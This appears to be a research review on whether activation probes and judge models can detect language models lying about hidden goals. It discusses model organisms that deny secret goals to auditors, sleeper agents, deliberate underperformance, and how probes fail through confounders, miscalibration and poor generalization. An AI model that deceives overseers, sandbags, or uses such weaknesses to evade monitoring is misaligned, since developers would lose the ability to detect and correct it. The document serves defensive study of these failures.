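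One reasonable reading is that the model has no such goal when serving free users and is telling them the truth, since the training kept its behaviour for them close to the original model's. This would also seriously limit audits, because someone who questioned the model as a free user would get a denial that even a perfect probe would classify as sincere, and would learn nothing about what the model does for enterprise customers.

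The other results probably come from the setting where the belief was most likely to be active, since Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies whose reasoning stated the secret. They then removed that reasoning and ran the model over the remaining text to collect activations. The belief was presumably active when the model wrote its denial, but it may have been less active during this second pass.

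### Whether models encode beliefs about themselves like facts

A probe trained on statements about cities can only work on statements about a model's goals if the model's beliefs about both are represented similarly in its activations. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is one of the few tests organised around this question. According to a *Literature Review* of it, the benchmark has 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven datasets. It sorts lies by whether the belief is about the world (the capital of France) or the model itself (whether it can use the internet), and by whether the model lied because it was prompted to or because of something it had learned in training.

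Detectors did well on checkable facts but failed systematically on lies about the model's own knowledge. The failures were clearest for language models acting as judges, which is unsurprising because nothing in a transcript shows whether a model is telling the truth when it says it doesn't know how to do something dangerous. These failures are weak evidence of how the model encodes the belief. The result for linear probes is more relevant, since the probes missed many lies of kinds that were absent from their training data. Cooney and colleagues report that the probes' balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings.

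Even so, the poor results cannot be attributed to the subject of the belief alone, because the datasets also differ in why the model lies and how reliable the labels are. In one dataset, a model chooses a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge after the user announces a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses, and its judgements conflicted with 34 percent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 percent of those on honest answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar problem with an earlier version of the data, in which Gemma 3 27B would give the wrong letter and then explain that it had done so deliberately. It is doubtful that such openly wrong answers should count as deception.

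The organisms allow a rough comparison with the training method held fixed. If beliefs about the model itself were harder to detect, probes should score lower on denials of a habit than on denials of knowing the user's gender. The did-you-lie probe does, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on the gender organisms and 0.74 on the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe shows the opposite pattern when it uses the follow-up question, scoring 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender organisms and at least 0.90 on four of the five habits from Cooney and colleagues. Without the follow-up question and with the reasoning left in, it scores higher on the gender organisms, as the did-you-lie probe does. Because the gap is inconsistent, these results don't support a separate encoding for beliefs about the self. They don't establish a shared encoding either, since a probe with enough capacity and varied training could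 detect several encodings at once.

### What else the probe might detect

The Apollo probe may be confounded because its training examples differ in whether the prompt asks for deception, while an organism's denial follows no such prompt. But the prompted control suggests that the probe learned something narrower than "an instruction to deceive". In that control, the system prompt told the model to deny knowing the user's gender, and the probe's AUROC was still only 0.68. The probe may have learned to recognise particular ways of asking for deception, or the state of a model that is about to misstate a fact from an encyclopedia.

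The topic of the question is another possible confounder. An organism lies only about its own habit and gives honest denials about other things, so a probe could do well by recognising the topic. Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed this by comparing two organisms that both deny having the same goal, though only one has it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The Bird Labs result also indicates that the probe responds to more than the topic, at least for that organism, because the lies to enterprise customers and the denials to free users were about the same goal.

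Believing one has a goal is still different from being about to act on it. In 2024, Anthropic described linear probes that predict when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave after a certain trigger, is about to do so. Anthropic trained the probes on generic exchanges in which someone asks the model "Are you doing something dangerous?" and it answers yes or no, and they reached an AUROC above 0.99. This is impressive transfer from very little data, but the sleeper agents were not denying anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cites the result as a sign that such models may just be carrying out a conditioned reflex. A probe could detect the start of that reflex even if the model had no belief about a goal.

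As a comparison for the probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and measured how probable "No" was relative to "Yes". This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms, the same as the probe's, and did much better than the probe on both gender organisms. Although these organisms deny their secrets in words, the probabilities they assign to "Yes" and "No" still indicate when they have been untruthful. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe can find a belief the model keeps out of its output entirely, which is when developers would most need one.

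### From a score to a verdict

Cooney and colleagues set the Apollo probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary instruction-following responses, and their results show that this threshold does not carry over to denials of a secret. The probe ranks a trained lie above an honest answer 75 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.75), but its classifications are barely better than guessing. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.68 at that AUROC. The did-you-lie probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, was already close to this limit.

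Small decisions about thresholds can also change a headline result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method was supposed to set the threshold from each response's average score, but the code used individual token scores pooled across all the responses. With the calibration corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The probe is still useful for detecting lies told in role-play, but the same method came close to chance on denials that models had been trained to give.

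What a verdict is worth also depends on how likely a lie was beforehand. Let *p* be the prior probability that a denial is a lie, *s* the share of lies that the probe flags and *c* the share of honest answers that it clears. After a positive result, the probability of a lie is

p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − c)]

If the prior probability that a model is lying is 10 percent, and a probe correctly classifies 65 percent of both lies and honest answers, a positive result raises the probability of a lie to 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.315), or about 17 percent. A negative result lowers it to about 6 percent.

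Other numbers are also compatible with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, though. A cautious probe could reach it by flagging 32 percent of lies and clearing 98 percent of honest answers. The table compares the two probes, again with a prior of 10 percent, and adds two results from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

| Probe | Lies flagged | Honest answers cleared | Suspicion after a positive | Suspicion after a negative |
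|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy 0.65, equal rates | 65% | 65% | 17% | 6% |
| Balanced accuracy 0.65, cautious | 32% | 98% | 64% | 7% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, median organism | 40% | 98% | 69% | 6% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, maths sandbagger | 5% | 98% | 22% | 10% |

A positive result from a cautious probe is a good reason to investigate further, which is all the weak hope requires. A negative result is weak evidence in every row of the table. The strong hope requires at least 95 percent confidence that the model does not believe it has the goal, and none of these probes reaches that level when the starting suspicion is 10 percent.

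Asking many questions does not easily solve this, because the probe's errors may be correlated. Three positive results from the 65 percent probe would raise the suspicion from 10 to 42 percent if their errors were independent. But if a belief is inactive in a certain context, or the probe follows a confounder, the probe will tend to make the same error on every question asked in that context. The rates in the table also come from organisms whose lies researchers could confirm from written reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds using each organism's own honest denials. Developers of a model whose goals nobody knows could set a threshold by asking about goals it almost certainly lacks, but they would have no confirmed lies from which to estimate how many the probe misses.

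## Whether broader training data produces a general probe

A claim about a model's own goals is very different from a claim about which country a city is in, so the obvious way to build a probe that works on both is to train it on more varied data. Researchers can add other kinds of claim, such as exam questions, lies told under pressure and denials of ability. They can also keep the simple facts but change the circumstances so that truth is no longer correlated with a particular confounder. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by adding true answers that break an instruction.

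Adding a kind of claim to the training data removes a confounder only if the confounder happens not to go along with lying in that kind. Suppose that each irrelevant property goes along with lying in half of all kinds of lie, independently from one kind to the next. The chance that a property does so in all six of six kinds is 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64, so out of 1,000 such properties, about 16 would remain after training on six kinds of lie and about one after training on ten. But real confounders do not vary independently across kinds of lie. Developers train chat models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a true answer is usually also an obedient one, whatever the subject, and adding more subjects would not separate truth from obedience.

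A large dataset doesn't help either if truthfulness and obedience remain linked in it. The largest training set in von Klinski and colleagues' comparison had 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.032 on the compliance test, so it almost always ranked an obedient falsehood above a disobedient truth. Their own probe was trained on simple facts about three topics, and it passed the test because that training data included cases where truthfulness and obedience conflicted. This targeted approach requires someone to identify the confounder first.

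### Twelve settings for lying

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried using broad training data to detect lies. The study, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings that encouraged them to say something false. In one setting, the prompt threatens a chess-playing model with deletion if it plays too well, and the model picks a poor move and then defends it. In another, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the right option. The model then chooses a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star.

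To label the answers, the researchers asked each question neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with all the background information and changed about a quarter of the labels.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer, with a single letter, whether they had lied in it. These detectors are not linear probes, because fine-tuning changes the network itself and the model outputs the verdict. The researchers trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the original model. Combining more datasets did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

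The detectors transferred only to deception that superficially resembled their training examples. Those trained on denials of one kind of ability also caught deliberate underperformance at chess, but those trained on factual lies did not catch lies in role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If it follows the star and then writes its justification from the content of the question alone, the label "lie" refers to something the detector cannot detect. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model changes its answer because of the user's opinion, without aiming to mislead anyone. Third, the context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may accept the company's story while in that role, and the detector would then learn to detect the change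 of context.

If many of the labelled lies are reflexes or changes of belief, they are not lies, and adding more such examples would only teach the detector more about each setting. In one sycophancy setting, 46 percent of the labels proved unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them, which gives some support for this. There is also some evidence that models lack access to the causes of their answers, since they judged transcripts better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about "you". But this difference could also arise because a model playing a role avoids admitting a lie to stay in character.

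### Whether a direction exists and whether training finds it

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. This need not conflict with the results above, because they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of claim it had trained on. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors also did well on that kind of test, scoring 0.95. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

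| Test | What a good result shows | What a poor result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every kind of claim, test on new examples of the same kinds | One classifier can separate true from false in all of them | No such classifier exists, or the training was inadequate |
| Train on some kinds, test on another | Training found something that also works for the new kind | Training did not find it, though it may exist |

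Contested claims have no agreed labels, so they can't be included in a probe's training data. The only relevant tests are therefore those that try a probe on a kind of question it wasn't trained on. On ordinary questions, such tests have given mixed results, fairly good in Cho and colleagues' experiments and much worse in Azizian and colleagues'.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked at both questions in the same model. They trained a logistic regression probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on other kinds of deception. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports in which a simulated trader could hide its use of insider information, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then searched the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary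 most, for a small set on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer well.

With about 15 components, AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trader's reports and 0.832 on underperformance, close to the results of probes trained on the test material itself. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that also works on these tests, but ordinary training had found a different one. Keeping only the components that the role-play probe relied on most did not improve transfer over using the full activations.

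The search needed labels from the test material, and nobody has such labels for contested claims. To avoid using test labels, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples at either end of each component, describe how they differed, and rate how well that difference was likely to generalize to other deception. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the trader's reports and 0.662 on underperformance, closing 78 and 25 percent of the gap, respectively. The gain was smallest on the task least like the training data, where a remedy is most needed. The study also covers only one small model and one training set, with 231 usable examples.

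### The choice of instructions

Ordinary training fits a probe to whatever best separates its two classes. In the Apollo probe, which Cooney and colleagues later found close to chance on trained denials, the two classes differ in the instruction before a fact. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5 percent.

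This result partly follows from the design, so it is weaker evidence against collecting more facts than it looks. The label records only which instruction the model received, and the probe never reads the end of the statement, so using different facts could hardly change the result much. The figure therefore does not apply to probes trained on truth labels.

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffing and concealment. Using the best pair for each of ten test datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. On one dataset, of lies about known facts told under pressure, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. However, the researchers chose each pair by its score on the test data, so some of the improvement is luck, and nobody could choose a pair this way for an unfamiliar kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe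 on these more varied pairs and tested it on 31 models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe.

Probes trained on the test datasets themselves had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. As in Yoo and Skapars' experiment, the activations contained enough information to separate the examples, but training on other data did not produce a probe that used it. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build a probe for each threat they care about instead of looking for a universal one. This is sensible for known threats with labelled examples, but it leaves open whether a probe can work on a new kind of claim.

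A label based on instructions can also differ from a label for lying. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here *d* is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 5 percent of the time when told to be honest and 90 percent when told to deceive, the instruction and lie labels agree on 92.5 percent of examples. A probe can do very well on such data by recognising the instruction. In one of Jayabahu's controls, the replies stated no value and so could not be lies, but probes could still tell which instruction the model had been given.

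### A larger collection with firmer labels

The best evidence for the broad approach comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their training data contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, ranging from edited conversations to games in which models deceive one another. Most of the falsehoods contradict the transcript or a well-known fact, so researchers can label them without working out what a particular model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong. By comparison, GPT-5 changed about a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' original labels.

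As the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, the probes got steadily better at detecting software agents that were secretly pursuing a side task, with no sign of levelling off. But the smaller training sets also drew equally from all 28 families, so this result shows the effect of adding more examples and doesn't test the effect of adding more kinds of falsehood.

The probes also did well on some kinds of falsehood that were not in the collection. One test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated as clearly false or clearly truthful. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A probe could have succeeded partly by recognising official phrasing. The labels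 depend on whether an answer is false, so the test covers disputed facts and does not measure how the probes handle opinions about policy.

Another test came closer to establishing what each model believed. The researchers selected exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then offered it an answer key that was sometimes wrong. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The most complex of the four probes, the small network also used to test denials of hidden goals, was nearly perfect on most of the models. So was a simple comparison of the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

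A linear probe may be too simple to benefit fully from so much variety. On held-out transcripts from the collection, linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.998 for the small network. When the probes monitored agents running on Kimi K3, linear probes scored 0.89 and the small network 0.98 in one test environment, with a wider gap in another. But a network's success is weaker evidence for a single truth direction than a linear probe's would be, because a network can learn to recognise several kinds of falsehood separately.

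Hollinsworth and colleagues' success is hard to compare with Hopkins and colleagues' failure because the successful detectors had cleaner labels and used activations from an unchanged network. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that methods using an unchanged network might do better than theirs. An experiment that varied only the number of families, with the total number of transcripts fixed and one type of falsehood left out, would show how much the variety itself contributes.

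### Probes and a judge in a contest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, later tested five of its linear probes on 28 datasets covering factual lies, secrets, underperformance and other deception. Every probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one other it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones, to a degree that chance would not explain. EleutherAI had fitted most of the probes to the contest's development data, which consisted largely of short false answers to factual questions, so these reversals are better evidence about narrow training than about the limits of broad training.

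Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that read only the text, did much better. It first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and classified the reply as honest or deceptive. Its mean AUROC on the contest's validation data was 0.926, compared with 0.644 for the best of the organisers' probes. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised EleutherAI's score only to 0.945.

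The judge benefited from having much of the same knowledge as the suspect. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, of which Gemma 3 27B reliably answered half correctly and half incorrectly. The reply to every question was the same claim not to know the answer. Three judges still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly predicted which denials were false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the judge's advantage was no longer distinguishable from chance.

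### What this means for claims about goals

A judge cannot use its own knowledge to identify another model's hidden goal. EleutherAI's judges did no better than chance on a model's denials about itself when no outside fact supplied the answer. A probe would be most useful in these cases, but training data for them are also the hardest to get.

The denials with the best-supported labels come from models that researchers trained to have a secret, mostly by one method and on two versions of Qwen. Training a probe on the denials of seven such models and testing it on an eighth would be a weak test of whether it works on unseen kinds of claim, because all eight would have learned their denials through similar training. The probe might only have learned to recognise denials produced by that training, and a model that had acquired a goal by accident might never have been trained to deny it.

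Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving goal denials out of the training data. They trained a separate probe for each model with a secret, using their general collection of falsehoods. The denials therefore tested the probes on an unseen kind of claim, and the good results on most of the models show that a probe can sometimes detect goal denials without goal labels in its training. It is unclear how much of this is due to the broader data, because the probes that did worse in Cooney and colleagues' tests had narrower training data but were also much simpler and read a single layer.

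Researchers could take the targeted approach here too, by training probes on many pairs of models where both deny having the same goal but only one has it, like the pair in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test. The goals would still be ones that the researchers had put into the models.

Yoo and Skapars' search for a better direction depends on knowing which denials are lies. Researchers could not repeat it if a broadly trained probe failed on a model whose goals nobody knew, so they could not tell whether the model lacked a usable direction or training the probe had failed to find it.
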